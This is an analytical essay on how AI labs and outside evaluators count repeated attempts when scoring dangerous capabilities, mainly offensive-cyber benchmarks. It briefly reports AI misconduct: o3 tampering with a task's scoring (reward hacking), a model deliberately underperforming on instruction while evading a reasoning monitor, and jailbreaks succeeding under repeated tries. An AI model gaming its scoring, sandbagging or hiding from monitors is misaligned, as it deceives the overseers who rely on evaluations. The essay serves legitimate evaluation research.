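Within one set of tests, Anthropic has reported averages for some and the best run for others. On the hardest SWE-bench Verified issues, it averaged over repeated runs and compared the result with a threshold of half the issues. It scores several of its own AI research tasks as speed-ups. Among these, it has reported the best speed-up for optimizing low-level numerical code and the mean for training a small language model.

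Using the best run makes sense for a warning threshold. If the best of many runs falls below the threshold, the developer can be fairly confident that the model lacks the ability, whereas a low mean could hide an occasional excellent run. But a best speed-up, like any best-of-n score, needs to be reported with the number of runs.

Google DeepMind tests AI research ability with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark that includes scores from human experts. In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google compared the model's best runs with the best human solutions. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, it gave an average score relative to the human one. The best of a set of runs can't score lower than their average, so a reader who compares the two results directly will underestimate the progress between the models.

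Comparing the model's best result with the experts' best is fair only if both sides made a similar number of attempts. A developer can rerun a model overnight, while each expert attempt takes a skilled person a working day, so the model will usually have had more chances to produce an exceptional result. The Gemini 3.1 Pro figure avoids this problem because it is an average, so it is better for judging whether the model typically matches an expert.

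## Results from outside evaluators printed in the cards

OpenAI also prints results from outside organizations that test its models before release, and each of them counts attempts in its own way. The card for o3 and o4-mini, published by OpenAI (2025), contains at least five kinds of score:

| Who ran the test | What it covers | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | capture-the-flag challenges | pass@12 |
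| Pattern Labs | hacking challenges | average success rate, and number of challenges solved |
| METR | technical tasks of different lengths | the task length at which the model succeeds half the time |
| Apollo Research | sabotaging another AI model when told to | best of up to five runs |
| Apollo Research | scheming against developers | share of at least 100 runs |

Apollo Research tests models for deception. It uses a rate for how often a model schemes and a maximum for how well it can carry out sabotage, so even one evaluator's scores in one card don't all mean the same thing.

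### Irregular: average success and challenges solved

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, supplied Google DeepMind's 50 hacking challenges and also tested o3. In the o3 card, it reported average success rates of 29% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 29% on simulated network attacks and 51% on evading detection. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

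Irregular groups o3's average success rates by skill and its counts of solved challenges by difficulty, so readers can't match them exactly. But if both cover the same 36 challenges, the overall average must lie between 29% and 51%, while o3 solved 23 of the 36 (64%). On the challenges it solved at least once, o3 therefore succeeded in between 45% and 80% of its attempts.

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long scenarios, allows a more exact calculation. The average success rate equals the share of scenarios solved at least once, multiplied by the success rate on those scenarios. The GPT-5.4 figures come from OpenAI's card for that model, and the newer ones come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

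| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Success rate on the solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11% | 5 of 11 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 7 of 11 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 | 66% |

Between GPT-5.4 and Astra, the share of scenarios solved doubled and the success rate on solved scenarios rose 2.7-fold. Comparing the two increases shows that most of the progress was in reliability.

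Interpreting the count and the average together still requires the number of attempts, which Irregular doesn't give in any of these accounts. Extra attempts tend to raise the count but not the average, so if Irregular ran Astra more often than GPT-5.4, the split between the two kinds of progress would change.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard "atomic" challenges, which are shorter tests, at least once, while Astra solved only 20. Yet Astra had a higher average success rate in every skill, with 100% against Sol's 94% on network attacks, 100% against 85% on vulnerabilities, and 52% against 51% on evasion. Because Astra averaged 100% in the other two skills, both challenges it never solved must be in evasion. Its evasion average was still slightly higher than Sol's, so it must have done better than Sol on the remaining evasion challenges.

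The two counts may not come from the same runs. Irregular's earlier article had reported averages of 98%, 91% and 56% for Sol, so Irregular evidently reran Sol or changed the test. The newer article gives no count for Sol.

Irregular's rules for a run can also differ between models. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, Irregular ran that model in OpenAI's own coding tool with web search, and resumed the run if the model gave up or asked for a hint, so giving up didn't count as a failed attempt. The two GPT-5.2 models ran in Irregular's harness. Even with the extra chances, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on network attacks and 72% on vulnerabilities, compared with GPT-5.2 Thinking's 100% and 80%. It also solved no CyScenarioBench scenario, while GPT-5.2 solved one. On OpenAI's own cyber range, GPT-5.3-Codex had done better than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

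### Best harness is not best attempt

For its newest benchmark, FrontierCyber, Irregular reports "best-harness success rates", meaning it tests a model in several scaffolds and reports the rate from the strongest one. The challenges use current, real software and devices with no planted flaws.

If a model succeeds at a challenge in four of ten attempts with one harness and two of ten with another, its best-harness rate is 40%. Under a rule that accepts any success, it would get full credit. The best-harness rate still estimates success on a single attempt, for someone who has already found the right tools. Picking the highest of several noisy rates inflates the estimate slightly, and Irregular doesn't give the number of harnesses.

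The FrontierCyber counts also depend on when Irregular made them. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in the first article and 34 of 226 in the second. If the only change had been 29 added challenges, Sol would have had to solve 15 of them, after solving fewer than a tenth of the original set. More runs, better scaffolds or replaced challenges probably explain part of the increase. Astra's 86 of 226 is best compared with Sol's 34 of 226, which Irregular measured on the same version of the benchmark. Comparing it with the 19 of 197 would make a 2.5-fold improvement look fourfold.

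### The UK institute: completions out of ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how many attempts reach the end of its cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, an early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder then reported a result for GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave higher figures for both models. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

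| Model | Attempts completed | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The early results, 3 successes against 2, are no evidence that either model was better, because two models can't split five successes more evenly. The later results, 6 against 3, are weak evidence. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, one model or the other would get at least six of them 37% of the time.

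Ten attempts per model can distinguish only models with very different success rates. If one model had 3 completions, another would need 9 for the difference to pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. If one had 6, even 10 completions by the other would fall just short. AISI would need about 40 attempts per model to reliably distinguish true rates of 30% and 60%, and nearly 300 to distinguish 20% and 30%. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so such comparisons would take a lot of computing.

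The newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts, and the early version completed it in 3 of 10. AISI's view that the newer version was stronger is also supported by results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the early version had never finished. If the early version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the combined totals are 9 of 20 for the newer version and 3 of 20 for the early one. Two equally capable versions would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

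AISI gets more information from the same runs by counting steps. Early Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on a count of completions. AISI ran several older models only five times at the full token budget, so their lack of completions is weaker evidence than Opus 4.6's, which comes from ten runs.

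For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI reports the average success rate over five runs per task (ten for models up to Claude Opus 4). In April it reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later AISI figures of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's score is higher than Mythos Preview's later score but lower than its April score.

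All four later percentages fit 105 attempts, which would be 21 tasks with five runs each. In that case, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Zero Energy: 12 out of 12

AISI's newest figures, from 1 December 2026, cover Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The counts were 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

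The score counts only completed runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving out broken runs is usual, but counting this one as a failure would have lowered the score to 92%.

The completion counts don't show which of the two Astra models has the higher success rate. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true rate could still be as low as 78%, and with 11 in 11, as low as 76%. But GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

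The "five hours" in Constantin's headline comes from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median.

### Apollo: which score is the 0.88?

In its sabotage tests, Apollo instructs a model to compromise another AI model, for example by making it perform worse, and grades the result on a scale that runs up to 1. The tests measure how well the model can carry out sabotage, not whether it would choose to.

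In the o3 card, Apollo reported the highest score from up to five runs. Some models and tests had fewer runs, sometimes only one, and Apollo got no results for certain o3 tests. By this measure, o3 averaged 0.58 across the tests, o4-mini 0.17 and o3-mini 0.05. The uneven run counts can distort comparisons, but probably not enough to explain the gap between o3 and o3-mini.

By the time of GPT-5.4, Apollo was reporting both a mean score (0.56) and a best-of-10 score (0.74). OpenAI printed both and described the model as comparable to GPT-5.2 but below GPT-5.3-Codex (0.88). The sentence doesn't make clear whether to compare the 0.88 with the mean or the best-of-10 score.

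In the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI calls the 0.88 a "mean best-of-10 score" and gives 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex on the same measure. The 0.88 should therefore be compared with GPT-5.4's 0.74, a gap of 0.14. Using the first number in the sentence instead would give a gap of 0.32, more than twice as large. The 0.74 is also close to GPT-5.2's 0.75, which explains why OpenAI called the two models comparable.

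The same confusion could hide progress since o3, because GPT-5.4's mean of 0.56 is slightly lower than o3's 0.58. If GPT-5.4's scores on a task roughly follow a bell curve, the gap between its mean and its best of ten implies a best-of-five score of about 0.70. o3's 0.58 combines tests with five runs and tests with fewer, so the comparable figure for GPT-5.4 is between 0.56 and 0.70. That suggests modest progress at most. Apollo may also have changed the tests, because the o3 card describes them as long-horizon and the GPT-5.3-Codex card as short-horizon.

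### METR: a fixed success rate and a varying task

Most evaluators measure a model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks, but METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. In OpenAI's summary of METR's tests, this "time horizon" was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini.

A time horizon is closer to pass@1 than to pass@k because it concerns reliability on one attempt. At a 50% time horizon, someone who could check the results and try three times would succeed about 88% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. AISI uses 80% for its cyber time horizons, and at that rate Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The required rate has less effect on the trend. In November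 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80%.

METR gives a score of 0 to any run that succeeds by reward hacking. o3 tried to reward hack in about 1% of all its attempts, but on one task, which asked it to speed up a program, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Without this rule, a best-of-24 score on that task would probably have measured only the tampering.

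### The US institute's o1 evaluation

The clearest account of repeated attempts is in the US and UK institutes' report on their joint test of o1, which they published separately from OpenAI's card. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) use pass@k, which they call Pass@N, for tasks where a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked.

The US institute gave each model ten attempts at all 40 Cybench challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and printed both measures:

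| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 27.5% |

o1 succeeded in 77% of its attempts at the 18 challenges it solved, so it was much more consistent on these than GPT-5.4 was on CyScenarioBench. Its lead over the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 points at Pass@10 but under 5 at Pass@1.

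The institute's table of results for every challenge shows where the difference came from. o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. It solved the first in all ten attempts, the second in three and the third in one. Each challenge adds 2.5 points to o1's Pass@10 score, but they add 2.5, 0.75 and 0.25 points to its Pass@1 score. At a success rate of one in ten, o1 would have about a one-in-three chance of missing the third challenge in another ten attempts.

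The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14 of 40 challenges (35%) in the US institute's test. Two months later, Anthropic also reported 14 solved, but it had run only 34 of the 40, so its rate was 41%.

The same report covers the UK institute's own 47 challenges, also with ten attempts each. It gives two Pass@10 scores for o1 on the apprentice-level challenges. The summary gives 46%, equal to the best other model, and the detailed results give 36%, ten points behind it. There were 13 challenges at that level, so 46% means o1 solved six, and no whole number of solved challenges gives 36%. The report also gives 36% as o1's score on apprentice-level vulnerability discovery alone, so someone probably copied that figure into the wrong sentence.

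## The reasons for choosing an attempt count

In their report on o1, the US and UK institutes explained that they counted retries on some tasks because a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked. The developers have explained their own choices less often. One explanation comes from a research paper rather than a system card. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, to be as good as possible at hacking and biology so that they could estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. The table compares their reason with those the three developers gave elsewhere.

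| Date | Who | Choice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | success within 128 attempts on interview coding | the problem includes its tests, so wrong answers can be thrown away |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | one attempt on SWE-bench Verified | the model can't see the tests |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | 32 games per codeword in MakeMeSay, a persuasion test | less variance in the grading |
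| 2025 | Wallace and colleagues | success within k attempts on CTFs, for a range of k | real attackers can retry until an exploit works |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | many attempts per cyber task | closer to how a motivated attacker behaves |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | more attempts for newer models | better signal on tasks that models rarely solve |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | one attempt on CVE-Bench | consistency affects cost and the risk of detection |
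| September 2026 | OpenAI | full credit for any success in five on ExploitBench | the benchmark's intended scoring |

Two of these reasons are about precision. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, and the score is the share of games it wins. Playing 32 games per word makes that share steadier without pushing it up or down. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for raising its attempt counts, but its score is the number of challenges solved at least once, so the extra attempts also raised the score. Wanting more precision is a good reason to run more attempts, but it doesn't by itself justify giving full credit when only one of them works.

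OpenAI used five attempts on ExploitBench to follow the benchmark's own rule. This lets readers compare its score with the public leaderboard, but it doesn't establish that five is the right number for judging danger.

### Success that anyone can check

Pass@k measures how often someone would succeed if they could tell which of k attempts worked. OpenAI's two choices for programming tests follow from this, since extra attempts are of little use to someone who can't identify a successful one.

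By this rule, models should get repeated attempts at CTFs, because a recovered flag shows at once that an attempt worked. Similarly, real attackers can usually see whether they have got into a machine.

But a flag only confirms success. CTF designers make sure that a solution exists, so it makes sense to keep trying after eleven failures. An attacker facing a real system doesn't know whether there is a way in, and might have good reason to try somewhere else by then. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that testers in these exercises tell the model exactly what to look for, while real attackers work under more ambiguous conditions. So pass@12 describes an attacker who is unusually persistent or already knows that the flaw is there.

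The rule also doesn't specify how large k should be. A flag is at least as easy to check as a unit test, yet OpenAI allowed 128 attempts at interview problems and 12 at CTFs. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts scores 92% with 128 attempts and 22% with 12. The amount of computation required may explain the difference, but OpenAI didn't give that as the reason. At up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, a hundred CTFs take as many as 72,000 rounds with 12 attempts each, and 768,000 with 128.

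OpenAI also has not applied the rule everywhere. CVE-Bench uses pass@1, even though someone who exploits a flaw in a web application can tell that it worked. On SWE-bench, an engineer can't see the hidden tests but can often reproduce the bug and run the project's existing tests, so several tries are useful, though less than pass@k would suggest. The fairest approach is probably the one OpenAI used for SRE-Bench in September 2026, when it reported both pass@1 and pass@4 and counted the tokens from all four trials. Readers can then see how much the retries improved the score and how many tokens they used.

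When nobody can check the answers, the only way left to use extra attempts is a majority vote. Wallace and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit biological knowledge, and it did not improve the score. OpenAI therefore probably lost little when it stopped using consensus@32, at least on this test, although gpt-oss may differ from the models of 2024.

### Consistency, cost and alarms

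OpenAI's case for a single attempt on CVE-Bench rests on its study of past incidents that caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. CVE-Bench tests the third skill, because OpenAI's experts consider its flaws relatively straightforward and the results therefore show how reliably a model exploits them. OpenAI writes that reliability matters for the cost of finding flaws and for evading systems that look for attempts at scale.

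The cost argument is sound for a single target. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so a success rate of 50% means two attempts and a rate of 5% means twenty. The argument is weaker for an average over many targets. Suppose a model exploits one flaw 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, which suggests two attempts per flaw, but exploiting both takes about 11 attempts in total. An attacker who can use either flaw needs only about one attempt.

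For detection, suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of raising an alarm that ends the operation. Every attempt then ends in success (probability p), in an alarm (probability (1 − p)d), or with the attacker free to try again. The chance of succeeding before an alarm is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm | Model that succeeds on 10% of attempts | Model that succeeds on 50% of attempts |
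|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% | 95% |
| 20% | 36% | 83% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

Pass@1 corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where the first failure ends the attack. The weaker model's pass@12 is 72%, about what it would achieve if 4% of failures raised an alarm. Choosing an attempt count therefore also means assuming how likely defenders are to notice a failure. Reliability matters more when defenders are better, and a modest alarm rate lowers the weaker model's success rate far more than the stronger model's.

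The AI company may also detect repeated attempts. The Frontier Model Forum describes monitoring for repeated probing, such as many queries from one user in an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques. Someone running a downloaded model faces no such monitoring, so a developer that releases a model's weights has a reason to assume more attempts than one that sells access through its own servers.

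This argument also fits the CTFs in the GPT-5.4 card reasonably well, for which OpenAI reports pass@12. An attacker can often develop an exploit against a private copy of the software, where nobody sees the failed attempts.

The attempt count for the cyber range is harder to justify. The range simulates an intrusion into someone else's network, where defenders are most likely to notice failures, yet one success in 16 trials counts as a pass. In one scenario, the network temporarily locks out an agent that trips too many of its defences at once, but the model still gets 16 fresh starts. OpenAI acknowledges that the scenarios lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. By its reasoning for CVE-Bench, the range should have the strictest count of the three, but it has the most lenient.

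(CVE-Bench itself is a mixed case. Its applications are free and open source, so a patient attacker could install one and practise on it. OpenAI withheld the source code and made the model probe the application remotely, which is closer to attacking a live site.)

The lenient counts matter less than they otherwise would, because OpenAI treats a model as possibly High only if it reaches the canary thresholds on all three tests. A model that succeeded on 8% of its attempts at every task would have a pass@12 of 63% on the CTFs but only 8% on CVE-Bench. The effect of this requirement depends on the CVE-Bench threshold, which the GPT-5.4 card doesn't include.

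### What 367 attempts would mean

The fullest discussion of retries by any of the developers is in the gpt-oss paper. Wallace and colleagues asked how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of OpenAI's professional CTFs. They fitted this curve to its measured results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

With α equal to 1, this is the ordinary formula for attempts that are independent and equally likely to succeed. A smaller α makes each further retry count for less. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. The paper's answer was 367 attempts. It describes this as feasible for a well-resourced group working in a sandbox, for instance searching open-source code for flaws, but says that needing so many attempts against live systems would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay undetected.

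I would trust the distinction more than the number. The paper calls the estimate naive, and 75% is an illustrative target, not a published threshold. The paper attributes the diminishing returns to correlation between retries, but a mix of easy and hard challenges would flatten the curve in the same way. The two explanations lead to very different predictions at large k. The fitted curve always approaches 100%, but if the model could never solve 30% of the challenges, no number of attempts would get it to 75%.

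At the price per attempt that Anthropic reported for CyberGym, 367 attempts would cost about $550 per challenge. Wallace and colleagues considered an adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Twelve attempts is a very small allowance for such an adversary, unless the target can notice the attempts.

Retrying is harder in laboratory work than in hacking. A hacking agent can restore a machine to its original state, run fifty copies in parallel and learn within hours which of them worked. Someone at a bench can get twelve answers from a model just as easily, but testing each one takes materials and perhaps days or weeks of work. A failure may also be hard to interpret, since the advice could have been wrong or the person could have carried it out badly. OpenAI treats this as a barrier in its biological threat model, where it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting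 over many steps. If a plan has five steps and the model's advice is right 60% of the time at each, the whole plan works the first time only about 8% of the time. This is another reason to average biology scores instead of counting success within twelve attempts.

### Ruling a danger out

The most general argument for a large k is that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one. The first error may lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs, while the second leads it to add safeguards it could have done without. Wallace and colleagues apply this logic to their cyber tests, where a good score doesn't show that a model is High but a poor one strongly suggests that it lacks key skills. A poor score is more convincing if the model had many attempts.

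Google gives a related reason for caution in its April 2026 framework. Outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them, so evaluations should be conservative. Google makes an exception for machine learning research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does. By that reasoning, generous counting suits the misuse tests, and an average is good enough for research ability. Google's recent practice fits this reasoning, although Google hasn't linked the two. It counts any success on the cyber challenges, and it used an average score on research tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

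OpenAI's practice fits less well. In March 2026 OpenAI used its test results to rule out High self-improvement capability in GPT-5.4. At least one of those tests, the 20 internal research problems, used pass@1, which is an odd measure for ruling something out. The definition of High partly justifies this, because it describes a mid-career research engineer, and an engineer who is right once in twelve tries, without knowing which time, isn't much use. But many proposed diagnoses can be checked by making the fix and rerunning the experiment, and a company with plenty of computing power could check several.

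A large k doesn't make a test conservative in every respect, either. In the o1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and says that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or different scaffolds might reveal more. It doesn't mention more attempts, although pass@12 is a lower bound on pass@100. Extra attempts mainly correct for bad luck. If a model fails because it lacks a tool or runs out of time, it will fail all 12 attempts for the same reason.

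Repeating a test also doesn't protect against a model that would deliberately underperform without being told to. OpenAI's results with Astra show why. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When testers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong.

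Overestimating a model's capabilities leads to false alarms. With 12 attempts, a model that succeeds on 6% of its attempts at every challenge scores 52%. Grading errors and unintended shortcuts also have 12 chances to produce a solve. Unnecessary safeguards then do some harm. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Astra's capabilities seem to justify those checks, but the capabilities of a model that crossed a threshold only because it was given many attempts might not.

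A developer could offset a generous k with a higher pass mark, but this would change what the test measures as well as how strict it is. For example, a model that succeeds on 13% of its attempts at every challenge would pass a threshold of 80% at pass@12 but fall far short of 50% at pass@1. A model that always solves 60% of the challenges and never solves the rest would pass the second threshold but not the first. Choosing between these thresholds requires deciding which model is more dangerous, and that depends on whether the attacker can retry without being detected.

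### The numbers nobody explained

None of these reasons explains the choice of 12 attempts. OpenAI's cards for o1-preview, o1 and GPT-5.4 give no reason for the number, and the GPT-5.4 card doesn't explain why a CTF gets credit for success within 12 attempts while a cyber range scenario gets 16. The four extra attempts at each CTF reduce the noise, which explains why OpenAI runs 16 attempts but not why it gives credit for success within 12.

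OpenAI may have chosen its attempt count as a compromise between cost and coverage, then kept it to compare models over time. That would be a reasonable motive, and also a reason to print results for several values of k, which requires no additional runs. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss by plotting pass@k as a curve.

Anthropic moved to pass@1 a month after it had argued for many attempts, and it didn't explain why. The move would make sense if pass@1 is for comparing models and repeated attempts are for judging risk, but Anthropic didn't draw that distinction in the Opus 4.5 card.

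### Thresholds that leave out the attempts

Capability thresholds rarely specify a number of attempts either. The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in January 2026. None of the thresholds specifies a number of attempts or a success rate. Meta's comes closest, because it requires "reliable exploitation" of critical flaws in popular software. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm, which depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed, but it gives neither figure.

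OpenAI's Critical threshold requires working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. That implies some number of targets but doesn't limit the attempts at each. Under a literal reading, a model that breaks into each system once in a thousand attempts would qualify.

A threshold like this can reasonably leave out the attempt count, since it describes an ability in the world and not a test score. The percentages used to represent it are test scores, so the count can matter. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives its four percentage thresholds for High capability in biology without specifying how many attempts a score should combine. This omission does little harm for a question test with an average score, but it would matter a great deal for a CTF test, where pass@12 can be many times pass@1.

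The closest thing to a threshold with an attempt count is Anthropic's pass@30 rule from February 2025 for moving on to its hardest hacking challenges. Anthropic used the rule only to decide which tests to run next, not whether the model needed stronger safeguards, but it shows that a company can specify the number of attempts in advance.

The Forum's guidance advises companies to state the assumptions in their threat models, including the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires. A number of attempts, or better a budget in money and time, would fit on that list. The Forum recommends no number of attempts for capability tests. It mentions repetition only for safeguards, where it suggests trying harmful prompts several times.

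OpenAI does something similar, and its safeguard tests are more explicit about attempts than its capability tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI plots how well the model resists jailbreaks against the number of attempts an attacker gets. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the attacker's success rate is pass@n. The card's cyber threat model also includes repeated attempts and users who spread a harmful project over several sessions or accounts.

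The attempt budget makes a large difference. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, so 8.5% got through. If an attacker could try each request 12 times, the share that got through at least once would be between 8.5%, if each request had the same result every time, and 66%, if the tries were independent. To misuse the model for hacking, an attacker has to get past its refusals and then succeed at the hack, and can retry at both stages. A single threat model could set the budget for both stages, so that the jailbreak and hacking tests apply to the same attacker.

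## Comparisons between developers that the differences undermine

Most published comparisons between developers put a score calculated by one company beside a score calculated by another. Reporters, leaderboards and the companies themselves all do this. According to a footnote on Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 4.7, the page's tables use the best reported versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

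Some of the resulting rankings hold because the gap between the scores is larger than any difference in attempts could produce. Others can be checked by recomputing both scores for the same number of attempts, if the developers ran the same tasks with similar tools and released the number of successes on each task. The remaining rankings are unsupported, either because the tasks or tools also differed or because the gap could be due to chance.

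### Cybench: the same challenges, different tests

Testers have chosen for themselves how many attempts a model gets on Cybench, a public benchmark that could otherwise have been a common measure. The benchmark's site ranks models by "Unguided % Solved", the success rate without hints about the intermediate steps, but that definition doesn't specify the number of attempts. The table shows seven scores for two Claude models. The Princeton figures come from the university's *Cybench* leaderboard.

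| Model | Tester | Challenges | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Princeton | 40 | one run | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US institute | 40 | pass@1, from ten attempts | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US institute | 40 | pass@10 | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Anthropic | 34 | solved at least once | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Princeton | 40 | average of two runs | 17.5% |
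| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 37 | pass@10 | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 34 | solved at least once | 44% |

Comparing scores from different testers can reverse a ranking. Anthropic's 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well above Princeton's 25% for OpenAI's o3-mini. But when Princeton ran both models, o3-mini solved ten challenges and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven.

The number of attempts doesn't explain all of the spread. The first two rows both estimate single-attempt success on the same 40 challenges, yet they differ by four challenges. The US institute's results for each challenge imply that the score from a single run of this model would vary by only about one challenge. The gap more likely arose because the institute used its own agent and fixed bugs in some of the challenges. So even two pass@1 scores on the full set aren't comparable if they come from different harnesses.

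US AISI and UK AISI warn that their results "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", partly because a scaffold may suit one model better than another. Their table also shows that the ranking of models can depend on k even when everything else is equal. At pass@1, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.2% and o1-preview scored 25.8%, but at pass@10 o1-preview led with 35.0% to Sonnet's 32.5%. Neither gap is meaningful, since one challenge is worth 2.5 points.

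Giving two models the same number of attempts isn't obviously fair either. On Princeton's leaderboard, o1-preview and the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet tie at 20%, but o1-preview's run cost $118 and Claude's cost $13, so nine Claude runs would cost about as much as one o1-preview run.

Some Cybench figures are partial credit for the subtasks a model completed, not the share of challenges it solved. A Stanford lab's *Cybench* page gives partial-credit scores of 0.198 for GPT-4o and 0.257 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's usual score for whole challenges is 12.5%.

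Scores also depend on which challenges are included. TakeOverBench, a site that collects benchmark results relevant to AI takeover scenarios, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, while Anthropic's single-attempt figure was 60%. Anthropic had left out three challenges. Counting those three as failures would turn 60% of 37 challenges into 55% of 40, so the two figures may describe the same performance.

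### Two Cybench rankings that survive

Some comparisons hold despite these differences, including the ranking on LLM Stats' *Cybench* leaderboard, which has only two entries, Claude Mythos Preview at 100% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking at 39%. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges and reported pass@1. Even if Mythos Preview had failed every attempt at the other five, it would have scored 87.5%. Grok's 39% can't come from one run of all 40 challenges, since each is worth 2.5 points, so it must be an average or come from a different set. If it was a pass@k score, Grok's single-attempt rate would be lower.

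The comparison covers models from different periods, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) dates from November 2025, five months before the Mythos Preview card. But Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as Grok 4.1 and had a pass@1 of 82% on 39 challenges, so Anthropic's lead was already large then.

AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports a longer rise, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mythos Preview. The scores in between mix single attempts with pass@30, so they don't form a reliable trend. The gap between the first and last scores is still large enough to show a rise. In the US institute's test, GPT-4o solved 27.5% of the challenges with ten attempts at each, and Mythos Preview solved at least 87.5% with one. But GPT-4o's single-attempt score in that test was 21%, so the size of the rise depends on which GPT-4o score is used as the starting point.

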